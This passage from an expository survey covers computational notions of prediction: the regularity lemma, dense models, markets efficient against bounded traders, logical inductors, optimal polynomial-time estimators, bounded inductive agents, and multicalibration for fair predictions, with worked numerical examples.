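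The tolerance has to be small. Every function's accuracy on these 100 inputs stays at or below 55% only if the two counts of 1s differ by at most 5. If the tests take the values +1 and −1, a difference of 5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.01, so building h may take up to 1/(4 × 0.01²) = 2,500 steps. The larger class must therefore include combinations of up to 2,500 functions.

If h takes values between 0 and 1, the proof gives each input the weight |g(x) − h(x)| and draws inputs in proportion to these weights. The average weight is at least δ, because a predictor that outputs 1 with probability h(x) errs with probability |g(x) − h(x)|. In the judges example, inputs with split votes get a weight of 0.5 and the others get 0.1. A's vote matches the verdict on 75% of the original inputs but only 58% of inputs drawn by weight. A smaller tolerance brings the second figure closer to 50%.

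This method guarantees a hardcore set containing only a δ share of the inputs, half of Holenstein's 2δ, because the set might include only inputs on which h is wrong. Holenstein's larger set also contains equally many inputs on which h is right, since a coin flip is right on half of a hardcore set. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) recovers the full 2δ from a predictor that is also calibrated.

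### Prime numbers and graphs

Trevisan and colleagues derive two other results from the regularity lemma. One is the *dense model theorem*, which Ben Green and Terence Tao developed to study prime numbers and which Tao and Tamar Ziegler generalized. The theorem applies to a small part R of a large domain when no simple test can distinguish a random member of R from a random member of the whole domain. If D is a subset containing a share δ of R, then there is a model M that contains about a share δ of the whole domain and that no test in the class can distinguish from D. Strictly, M is a weighting of the inputs, not a set.

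To prove this, let g be 1 on D and 0 on the rest of R, and find a simple stand-in h for g using only inputs from R. The average of h over R is then about δ. Since h can be computed for every input in the domain, and simple procedures can't distinguish R from the domain, the average of h over the whole domain must also be about δ. Weighting each input x by h(x) gives M.

Green and Tao proved that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, from about one number in 23 near 10¹⁰ to about one in 230 near 10¹⁰⁰. But they make up a constant share of a certain pseudorandom set of integers, so they have a dense model. Endre Szemerédi's theorem shows that a dense set contains a constant fraction of all progressions of any given length. If the primes contained no progressions of that length, they would be distinguishable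 from their model, so they must contain some.

Reingold and colleagues gave a proof of the dense model theorem that is efficient enough for cryptography, and applied it to pseudorandom generators with flawed seeds. If an attacker restricts the seeds to an unknown eighth of the possible ones, the outputs may no longer look uniformly random, but they still look like draws from a distribution in which no string has more than eight times its uniform probability.

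The second result is a lemma about graphs by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan. In a social network, let each input be a pair of people, and let g be 1 if they are friends and 0 otherwise. Each test is defined by two separate groups of people, and it gives 1 to pairs with one person in each group and 0 to all others. The stand-in h is a simplified network with a friendship probability for each pair. It gives the number of friendships between any two separate groups to within ε times the number of all pairs in the network. With ε = 0.1, h can be built from at most 25 pairs of groups, however large the network is.

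### Simple predictors in a complex world

By the regularity lemma, however complicated Nature is, some combination of at most 25 of the tests gives a predictor against which no test in the class has an advantage above 0.1. Passing the tests at that tolerance is therefore no evidence that a predictor has any ability this combination lacks.

The factoring test in the previous section was much harder to pass than the tests in the regularity lemma, because it took many outcomes together as input and the forecaster had to pass it on every possible sequence. Each test in the regularity lemma takes one case as input, and the proof constructs h for one particular g.

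The lemma also leaves open how to find h. Every step in constructing h requires a test that still detects an error, and Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan point out that learning h from examples may be computationally hard even when g is simple. Suppose g is a pseudorandom function with a 100-bit key, and the class contains the function for every possible key. Then g is itself one of the tests, so the constant prediction 1/2 fails. But someone who sees only examples of g has no feasible way to find that test among the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. A tester without the key has the same difficulty, and might accept the constant prediction even though a test in the class detects its error.

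## Markets that polynomial-time traders cannot exploit, 2009 to 2024

Economists call a market efficient when prices already reflect all available information, so that nobody can profit by trading on it. Yet some traders seem to profit consistently using only past prices. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) reconciles the two by defining efficiency relative to a trader's computing resources. A market is efficient with respect to a given amount of time or memory if no strategy within that limit makes a profit. The same market can then be efficient for a day-trader and inefficient for a hedge fund with better computers.

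### Traders with limited memory

In their model, a trader sees the last m price changes and bets on the direction of the next one. Suppose the changes repeat the pattern −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two changes and has just seen −1 and then 1 should bet on a fall, which is right two times out of three. A trader who remembers five changes can always tell where the market is in the pattern, so every bet is right.

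For every m, some market is efficient for traders who remember the last m price changes but not for those who remember one more. In an example for m = 2, three fair coin tosses set three changes to +1 or −1, the fourth change is their product, and then the process starts again. Two consecutive changes carry no information about the next, so a trader who remembers only two gains nothing on average. A trader who remembers three multiplies them and predicts every fourth change correctly.

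Trading also alters the market, because in the model a correct bet moves the price change closer to zero. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market in which a long-memory trader can gain 2 points per repetition of the pattern, or 4 if a short-memory trader has traded first. In the original market, two stretches look identical to the long-memory trader but lead to opposite changes. The short-memory trader finds a profit just before one of them and reduces a change there from 30 to 29, which makes the two stretches distinguishable. Another long-memory trader would have found a profit before both stretches and reduced both changes, so the stretches would still look the same. Weak traders can therefore remove every profit they can find and, in doing so, increase the profit available to a stronger one.

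Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that the usual notion of efficiency is implausible without limits on traders' computation. If prices fully reflected everything in past prices, he reasons, the market could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. He cites a survey of finance professors in which most of the nearly 650 respondents believed the US stock market to be efficient in this sense, while most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. A definition that specifies the traders' computational resources avoids the conflict, because prices then have to reflect only what those traders could work out.

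### Prices for mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to mathematics. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

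Their alternative is a market in which a share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the market assigns φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. The sentence corresponds to the input x, and its truth or falsity to the outcome y. A slow program, the *deductive process*, outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day n it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

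A *trader* is a program that issues orders on each day n, using a number of steps polynomial in n. An order specifies how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The trader builds this function from prices and fixed fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by quantities that are at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so the number of shares ordered varies continuously with the prices.

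Until a proof appears, nobody knows what a share is worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in many possible *worlds*, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world W is plausible on day n if it agrees with all the sentences published so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. With W(φ) equal to 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise, one day's order for s shares of φ adds

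s × (W(φ) − Pₙ(φ))

to the trader's net worth in W. The bettor in defensive forecasting has the same formula for a gain.

A trader *exploits* a market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days. A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and then gains 50 cents a day without end, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total, and the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ". At least one is now true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if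 neither is ever proved.

### Why orders must be continuous

A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "On day n, this sentence costs less than 50 cents." A trader should buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. A trader allowed to switch abruptly at 50 cents would profit at any price. If orders must vary continuously with the price, the market can set a price at which the trader orders nothing, as in defensive forecasting. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this restriction as giving traders only finite precision in reading prices. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents over time.

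The same sentences show that a logical inductor can't be as fast as its traders. If a polynomial-time program computed the prices, a trader could run it, learn the price of the day's self-referential sentence in advance, and place a fixed order to buy or sell one share. This order is continuous because it doesn't depend on the price. Each trade gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence. The trader would exploit the market by waiting for one share to settle before trading the next.

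### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor from three parts. The first part sets prices that a single trader can't profit from. If the day's orders involve k sentences, each possible list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. A rule adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous and maps the cube into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1, or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit.

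Suppose one trader uses only the fact that exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true. If φ is priced at p and "not φ" at q, it orders 1 − p − q shares of each. A second trader assigns φ a 70% chance and orders 0.7 − p shares of it. Their combined order for each is zero only if p + q = 1 and p = 0.7, so "not φ" costs 30 cents. Neither trader had its own estimate of that price, and the first trader's rule does not depend on what φ means.

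The prices at the fixed point may be irrational, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, the second part scales down the trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged.

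The third part combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It runs through a list of all programs paired with polynomial time limits, starts the k-th trader on day k, and includes a copy of it for every budget b = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each copy's orders have the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The copies' possible losses then total at most $2, since

Σ b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = 2,

where the sum covers all k and b. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The combined trader holds a fixed share of that copy's winnings and loses at most $2 on everything else, so it would exploit the market as well. But the price setter prevents the combined trader from gaining even $1. No polynomial-time trader can therefore exploit the market.

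Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn pool gamblers in a similar way, but to produce outcomes that no gambler can beat. Here the outcomes are mathematical facts, and the construction must find prices for them.

### Patterns in proofs

The definition refers only to profit, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from it, each by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For instance, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time.

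The limiting prices are consistent probabilities, equal to 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that can be disproved. The limiting price of a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, yet own an unlimited number of shares that are worth $1 each in some plausible world. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), relates the limit to sequence prediction. For any lower semicomputable predictor, the limiting prices of symbols that do not appear in the axioms give every finite string of bits at least a constant fraction of the probability that the predictor gives it.

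Other methods also reach consistent probabilities in the limit, but logical inductors are distinguished by prices that can follow a pattern long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, .... By the *provability induction* theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, φₙ might be the sentence that a particular slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. This sentence is quick to write down even if running the program on n takes longer than the age of the universe.

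If the price of φₙ fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at that price, wait for the proof, earn at least 5 cents, and repeat. It would never have more than $1 at risk, and its gains would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

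Prices also become consistent across logically related sentences. For the slow program, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1 even if no trader can tell which is true. A logical inductor also comes to expect no change, on average, in its own prices. As n grows, the gap between the price of φₙ on day n and the market's expectation, on that day, of its price on a given later day shrinks toward zero.

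### Calibration

Calibration holds in a weaker form. Suppose each sentence in a sequence has a proof or a disproof, and the market prices infinitely many of them at about 80 cents. As the sequence goes on, the fraction of those sentences that are true comes close to 80% again and again, and if it converges, it converges to about 80%.

The second case can arise even when the prices are reasonable. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and each cluster depends on a different, very remote digit of π. All the sentences in a cluster are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A trader with no way to compute the digits should accept a price of 50 cents for each sentence. If the fourth cluster turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the fifth turns out false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. The prices look badly calibrated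 both times, although 50 cents was the right price throughout.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for sentences whose truth can be determined quickly. Suppose a polynomial-time rule, which may also depend continuously on past and present prices, gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1. If the sentences with positive weight are far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can determine whether each is true before the market prices the next such sentence, then the weighted average of price minus truth value approaches zero. Each weighting rule is a test for one kind of bias, much like the tests in the regularity lemma, but the average is taken over time.

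### Why late digits of π cost 10 cents

The Ackermann function A grows so fast that even A(4), in the usual definition, is far too large to write out. Sentences of the form "digit number A(n) of π is a 7" are quick to write down but take extremely long to settle. A reasoner who can't calculate the digit should presumably give such a sentence a probability of 10%.

The theorem behind this uses a definition of pseudorandomness close to von Mises's collectives. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if 10% are true in the long run under every weighting that a polynomial-time rule with access to the market's prices can produce. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for such a sequence, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

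Suppose instead that the price fell below 8 cents infinitely often. A trader could follow these rules:

1. Above 9 cents, buy nothing. Below 8 cents, buy one share. In between, buy a fraction of a share that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the price falls, so that the order is continuous.
2. Never hold more than one unsettled share in total. To find out whether old shares have settled, use part of each day's computing time to rerun the early days of the deductive process.

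Since old shares eventually settle and the price keeps falling below 8 cents, the trader buys an unlimited number of shares. Its purchases are a weighting of the kind in the definition, so in the long run 10% of the shares pay $1. Each share costs at most 9 cents and returns 10 cents on average, for an average profit of at least 1 cent. After 10,000 shares, the trader can expect to be about $100 ahead, with at most one share still unsettled. It exploits the market because its gains are unbounded while its losses are bounded. If the price were above 12 cents infinitely often, a trader could exploit the market in the same way by selling shares.

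The argument depends on the unproved assumption that no polynomial-time rule can pick out the sevens among these digits. It also applies to a sentence's price only until the deductive process settles that sentence, after which the price moves towards 0 or 1. For each sentence, the market shifts from behaving like predictor A in the hidden-rule example, which gives every case the same probability, to behaving like predictor B, which is always right.

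### What the guarantee leaves out

An inexploitable market can still lose money to its traders, provided that each trader's winnings are finite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing all the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. This holds even if every price is set to zero for the first billion days. A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether a market is a logical inductor.

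For the market constructed above, the proof does limit each trader's winnings. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars from day k onwards, because the combined trader gains less than $1 and loses at most $2 on the other copies. For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. At a profit of 1 cent a share, the market could misprice more than 600 million shares before the trader reached this limit. Useful programs would come much later in the list. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, so if the list is in order of length, a typical one has k in the hundreds of thousands or more. The limit on its winnings then has over 100,000 digits.

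It is also impossible to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every b, a day after which the price stays above 1 − 1/b. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches, one for a proof and the other for a b and a day after the computed one when the price is at most 1 − 1/b. If the sentence has no proof, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always end with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs, so no logical inductor over such a theory has a computable rate of convergence that covers all theorems. Useful rates may still exist for narrower families of sentences.

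Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and David Krueger raise another objection in their research agenda *ARCHES* (2020): the theory rules out certain failures but puts no upper bound on a bounded reasoner's abilities. One logical inductor might price a claim about a digit of π at 10 cents for a thousand years, while another, with more computing time per day, prices it correctly within a week. The theorem on pseudorandom sequences doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if no weighting based on the market's own prices picks out the true sentences, and prices that reveal the digits make such a weighting easy. Inexploitability alone therefore doesn't show how far a market is ahead of its traders.

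Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and can't direct its effort towards a particular question such as Goldbach's conjecture. Its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly they appear. It also doesn't become certain of every true generalization after seeing enough examples, though they note that no computable method can do this and be consistent in the limit. They leave open whether a practical version, with simple traders and approximate prices for a narrow subject, would work well.

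### Optimal estimates in polynomial time

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, avoids some of these difficulties by considering questions of a fixed size, drawn from a known distribution, instead of all mathematical sentences. The paper begins with a bet. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For this N the proportion is about 0.06. The number is odd, which doubles the chance. It isn't divisible by 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/2, or by 5, which multiplies it by 5/4:

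0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 22%

If 1/ln N is not rounded to 0.06, the result is 24%. At 22%, a $1 bet that the number is prime has an expected profit of 0.22 × 10 − 0.78 × 1 = $1.42, so it is worth taking. The bet would lose, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

The true probability p* is 0 here, and 22% reflects only what quick mental arithmetic can establish. A computer would not need the estimate, since polynomial-time programs can test whether a number is prime. Kosoy's theory is about questions that are hard even for such programs. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a polynomial-time predictor p whose mean squared error is at most ε above that of any other polynomial-time predictor q, where ε shrinks as the inputs grow. If one-way functions exist, there are yes/no questions for which the constant 1/2 is optimal, as it is for predictor A.

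#### The orthogonality condition

Kosoy also gives a second condition, which requires that p's errors have almost no correlation with any polynomial-time test s:

|E[s(x) × (p*(x) − p(x))]| ≤ ε

This condition is multiaccuracy, which the regularity lemma requires of its stand-in. The test class here is all polynomial-time functions, whose values we can assume lie between −1 and 1.

The two conditions are nearly equivalent. If some test s has correlation c with the error p* − p, then the polynomial-time predictor p + c × s has a mean squared error at least c² lower than p's, by the calculation behind the regularity lemma. So if no polynomial-time predictor improves on p by more than ε, no test's correlation with the error can exceed √ε.

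For the other direction, let q be any polynomial-time predictor. Expanding the square gives

E[(q − p*)²] = E[(p − p*)²] + E[(q − p)²] + 2 × E[(q − p) × (p − p*)].

Both p and q run in polynomial time, so q − p does too and is one of the permitted tests. The last term is therefore at least −2ε, and q can't beat p by more than 2ε.

A test can also use the predictions, because computing p(x) takes only polynomial time. For example, a test that outputs 1 when p(x) is between 0.6 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise, checks whether predictions in that range are calibrated. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators are calibrated in this sense, as long as enough inputs receive predictions in the range.

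The expanded square also shows that two optimal estimators must nearly agree. If p satisfies the orthogonality condition and q's error is at most ε above p's, then E[(q − p)²] is at most 3ε. With ε = 0.001, their predictions typically differ by at most about 0.055. The argument fails for predictor B in the hidden-rule example because B takes more than polynomial time, so the difference between B and A is not a permitted test. Passing all the tests therefore nearly determines the predictions of a predictor that is no more powerful than the tests, but constrains a more powerful predictor much less.

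#### When an optimal estimator exists

In the regularity lemma, the stand-in has to be larger than its tests. Kosoy puts the predictor and the tests in the same class, so it isn't obvious that a suitable predictor exists. One theorem proves that one exists for every problem if the predictor may use a short *advice string*, which can depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. The advice is the best short program for inputs of that size, and finding it may be extremely slow or impossible for a computer. The theorem also uses a looser standard of small error, under which polynomially more computing time never brings more than a small improvement.

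No such advice is needed if an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. For instance, multiplying two random numbers produces a factoring question whose answer is known. The estimator then tries every program up to length ℓ on ℓ⁴ generated questions and uses the program with the smallest squared error. For ℓ = 10, that means about 2,000 programs and 10,000 questions.

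Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all inputs of a given size have the same answer, but no efficient program can find it. One bit of advice gives a competing estimator the exact answer. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal without advice stays optimal when its competitors receive a few bits of advice, so it would have to be almost perfect on this problem, which no efficient program without advice can be.

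### Agents that test promises

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but makes no decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, adapt the idea to an agent that repeatedly chooses from a set of options. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time and never learns what reward the other options would have given. Programs called *hypotheses* replace the traders. In each round, they recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent also chooses an option and estimates its own reward.

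The agent is a *bounded rational inductive agent* if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent gets this evidence by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and adding up the actual reward minus the promised reward. This running total must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

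Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment or the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its total never falls, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, they pay 0.5 on average, so it has no lasting grounds to reject this hypothesis either. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 when the sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6.

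Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn at least 0.545 a round in the long run, and hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 raise this bound to 0.55. Always taking the sure payment earns 0.45 and always taking the digit earns 0.5, so the agent has to take the digit when the sure payment is low and the payment when it is high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this kind of result for all payoffs that are random in the sense of von Mises, Wald and Church relative to rules that run within a suitable time limit.

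They build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test.

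The auction gives a guarantee for a finite number of rounds only for the first requirement. No hypothesis's balance can fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimate is at most the total allowance paid out. The paper's example gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t. After 10,000 rounds the allowances total about 16, so the average overestimate is at most 0.0016. But allowances this small make retesting very slow. Hypothesis 10 would need about 10⁴³ rounds to accumulate one unit from its allowance. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) also satisfies the paper's conditions and shortens the wait to about 2,600 rounds, but it raises the limit on the average overestimate after 10,000 rounds to about 0.033.

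The auction adds little computing time, unlike the logical inductor's search for prices. If each hypothesis takes at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent can run in g(t) × q(t) steps, where q may grow as slowly as one likes. It can't run within g(t) steps, except in trivial cases. If it did, one of the hypotheses could simulate the agent, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never collect the evidence it needs to reject the hypothesis.

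Oesterheld and colleagues say that their theory doesn't determine how best to spend ten hours of computing time on a single problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, and they hold that no theory can. Their agent learns to bet sensibly on digits of π only after many rounds. Its estimates also need not be consistent with one another, as a logical inductor's prices eventually are, and they leave open whether a modified criterion could ensure this.

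## Multicalibration, from 2018

The regularity lemma's tests compare predictions with true probabilities over chosen sets of inputs. Research on the fairness of lending and medical algorithms arrived at the same condition, with groups of people as the tests. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for that community, but its creditworthy members can't get a loan. The paper proposes a remedy called *multicalibration*, which became the title of the 2018 conference version.

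### Calibrated overall, wrong on two groups

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, half from group A and half from group B, and a predictor gives each applicant either a 70% or a 30% chance of repaying. The table shows two ways the loans could turn out.

| Group | Forecast | Applicants | Repaid, case 1 | Repaid, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 250 | 200 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| A | 30% | 250 | 100 (40%) | 50 (20%) |
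| B | 70% | 250 | 150 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| B | 30% | 250 | 50 (20%) | 100 (40%) |
| Both | 70% | 500 | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Both | 30% | 500 | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |

In both cases the predictor is calibrated over all applicants. In case 1, every forecast is 10 points too low for group A and 10 points too high for group B. A lender who requires a 75% chance of repayment would turn down 250 members of A, 80% of whom would repay. In case 2, each group's average forecast is right, at 50%, but only because the errors at the two forecast values cancel.

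Three conditions separate these cases. Let C be a class of groups, and let c(x) be 1 if x belongs to group c and 0 otherwise. Let 1ᵥ(x) be 1 if the prediction p(x) equals v, and 0 otherwise. *Multiaccuracy* requires, for every group c in C,

|E[c(x) × (y − p(x))]| ≤ ε.

*Calibrated multiaccuracy* adds calibration over the whole population:

Σᵥ |E[1ᵥ(x) × (y − v)]| ≤ ε.

*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group c in C:

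Σᵥ |E[c(x) × 1ᵥ(x) × (y − v)]| ≤ ε.

In case 1, the multiaccuracy error is 0.05 for each group, because each group is half the population and its forecasts are off by 0.1. In case 2, the multiaccuracy error is 0, so the predictor satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy. The multicalibration error is 0.05 in both cases.

The true probabilities always satisfy multicalibration, but they can violate other definitions of fairness that require equal error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of forecasting rain for ten winter days in two cities, where the chance of rain each day is 80% in the first and 20% in the second. Suppose it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The true probabilities gave the first city's dry days an 80% chance of rain and the second city's only 20%, but nobody could have identified the dry days beforehand.

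### Small groups and rare predictions

The averages in these formulas run over the whole population, so errors on small groups and rarely used predictions have little effect, as in the wet-season example. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure each gap within the group. This protects small groups better but requires explicit exemptions, because an average can't be estimated reliably from a handful of people. Their class contains only groups above a minimum share γ of the population. Within a group, they sort predictions into bins and ignore bins with very few members. With ten bins and a permitted gap of α = 0.1, they ignore any bin that holds less than 1% of the group, so at most 10% of the group is exempt.

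### Finding and correcting gaps

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with p(x) = 1/2 for everyone, or with an existing predictor.
2. Look for a group and a bin in which the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than α. If there is none, stop.
3. Add the difference to the predictions of the group's members in that bin, keep the results between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

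In both cases in the table, four corrections replace the two forecasts with 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the mean squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.20.

The bins depend on the predictor, unlike the tests in the regularity lemma, so a correction can create a new gap. Suppose the algorithm raises some women's forecasts from 30% to 40%. This adds young women to the young people with a forecast of 40%, and if these young women repay less often than the other women, the forecast may now be wrong on average for that group of young people. The process still ends, because every correction reduces the squared distance to the true probabilities, but it can take much longer than multiaccuracy. If α = 0.1, every group holds at least 10% of the population, and the averages are exact, multiaccuracy takes at most 250 corrections when every forecast starts at 1/2. Multicalibration with ten bins may take up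 to 25,000.

In practice the averages come from a sample, and each correction depends on earlier results from that sample. Later averages could then reflect chance features of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with a technique from *differential privacy*, which adds noise to hide the influence of any single record.

### Searching with a weak agnostic learner

Checking every group in step 2 can take a very long time. If there are 100 yes/no attributes, and each group consists of everyone with a given combination of values on some four of the 100, there are about 63 million groups.

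A *weak agnostic learner* is an algorithm that uses labelled examples to look for a function correlated with the labels. If some member of a given class correlates with the labels above a set threshold, the learner returns a function that also correlates with them, though perhaps much less. This function need not belong to the class. The learner is "weak" because the correlation it finds may be smaller, and "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any member of the class fits the labels well.

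We can look for a gap in the 70% bin by labeling everyone in the bin with the error y − p(x) and everyone else with 0. Once the bin's overall average is right, membership in any sizeable group with a gap correlates with these labels. The learner then returns a function that also correlates with them, and adding a small multiple of this function to the predictions in the bin brings them closer to the true probabilities.

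Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that any method for learning multicalibrated predictors can be used as a weak agnostic learner for the same class. So no method can avoid the search problem in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for some classes grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups.

Multiaccuracy is weaker. Casacuberta and colleagues showed that a multiaccurate predictor can be useless for guessing outcomes even when a simple rule in the class does well. For example, suppose two groups of equal size repay 75% and 25% of their loans, so guessing by group is right three times out of four. A predictor could treat them as follows:

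| Group | Share of group | Forecast | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half | 100% | 50% |
| A | half | 50% | 100% |
| B | half | 0% | 50% |
| B | half | 50% | 0% |

The average forecast is right for each group. But whatever the forecast, half of the people who receive it repay, so the forecasts alone carry no information about who will repay.

Adding calibration over the whole population removes this weakness. Let g(x) be 1 where some rule in the class guesses yes and −1 where it guesses no. The share of its guesses that are right minus the share that are wrong is

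E[g(x) × (2y − 1)] = E[g(x) × (2p(x) − 1)] ≤ E[|2p(x) − 1|].

The equality follows from exact multiaccuracy. If p is also calibrated, the last quantity is the margin of right over wrong guesses for the rule that guesses yes whenever p(x) is above 1/2. That rule therefore does at least as well as every rule in the class. According to Casacuberta and colleagues, calibrated multiaccuracy is little harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone.

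### How much data it takes

For the error measured by the formula above, the original algorithm needs about ε⁻⁷ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) showed that the best possible rate is about ε⁻³ when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Calibration alone takes about ε⁻², because the predictor can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. A fixed number of groups also takes about ε⁻², because k groups divide the population into at most 2ᵏ cells and the predictor can give each cell its average. For ε = 0.01, the rates ε⁻⁷, ε⁻³ and ε⁻² give 10¹⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁴ examples.

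The proof that ε⁻³ examples are necessary uses an ordered list of about 1/ε inputs whose true probabilities, p*, rise in small steps. Roughly speaking, each probability also has an unknown shift of about ε up or down. Here, passing the tests does imply being close to p*, because a few well-chosen groups can tightly constrain the predictions on such a short, ordered list. Any multicalibrated predictor is then so close to p* that its predictions reveal the pattern of shifts. Detecting one shift takes about 1/ε² examples, so detecting shifts at 1/ε inputs takes about 1/ε³.

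The first methods to reach this rate produced randomized predictors, which can give two identical applicants different forecasts. In June 2026, Noarov and Roth achieved the same rate with a deterministic predictor (*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*). Earlier deterministic methods needed about ε⁻⁶ examples, or 10¹² for ε = 0.01.

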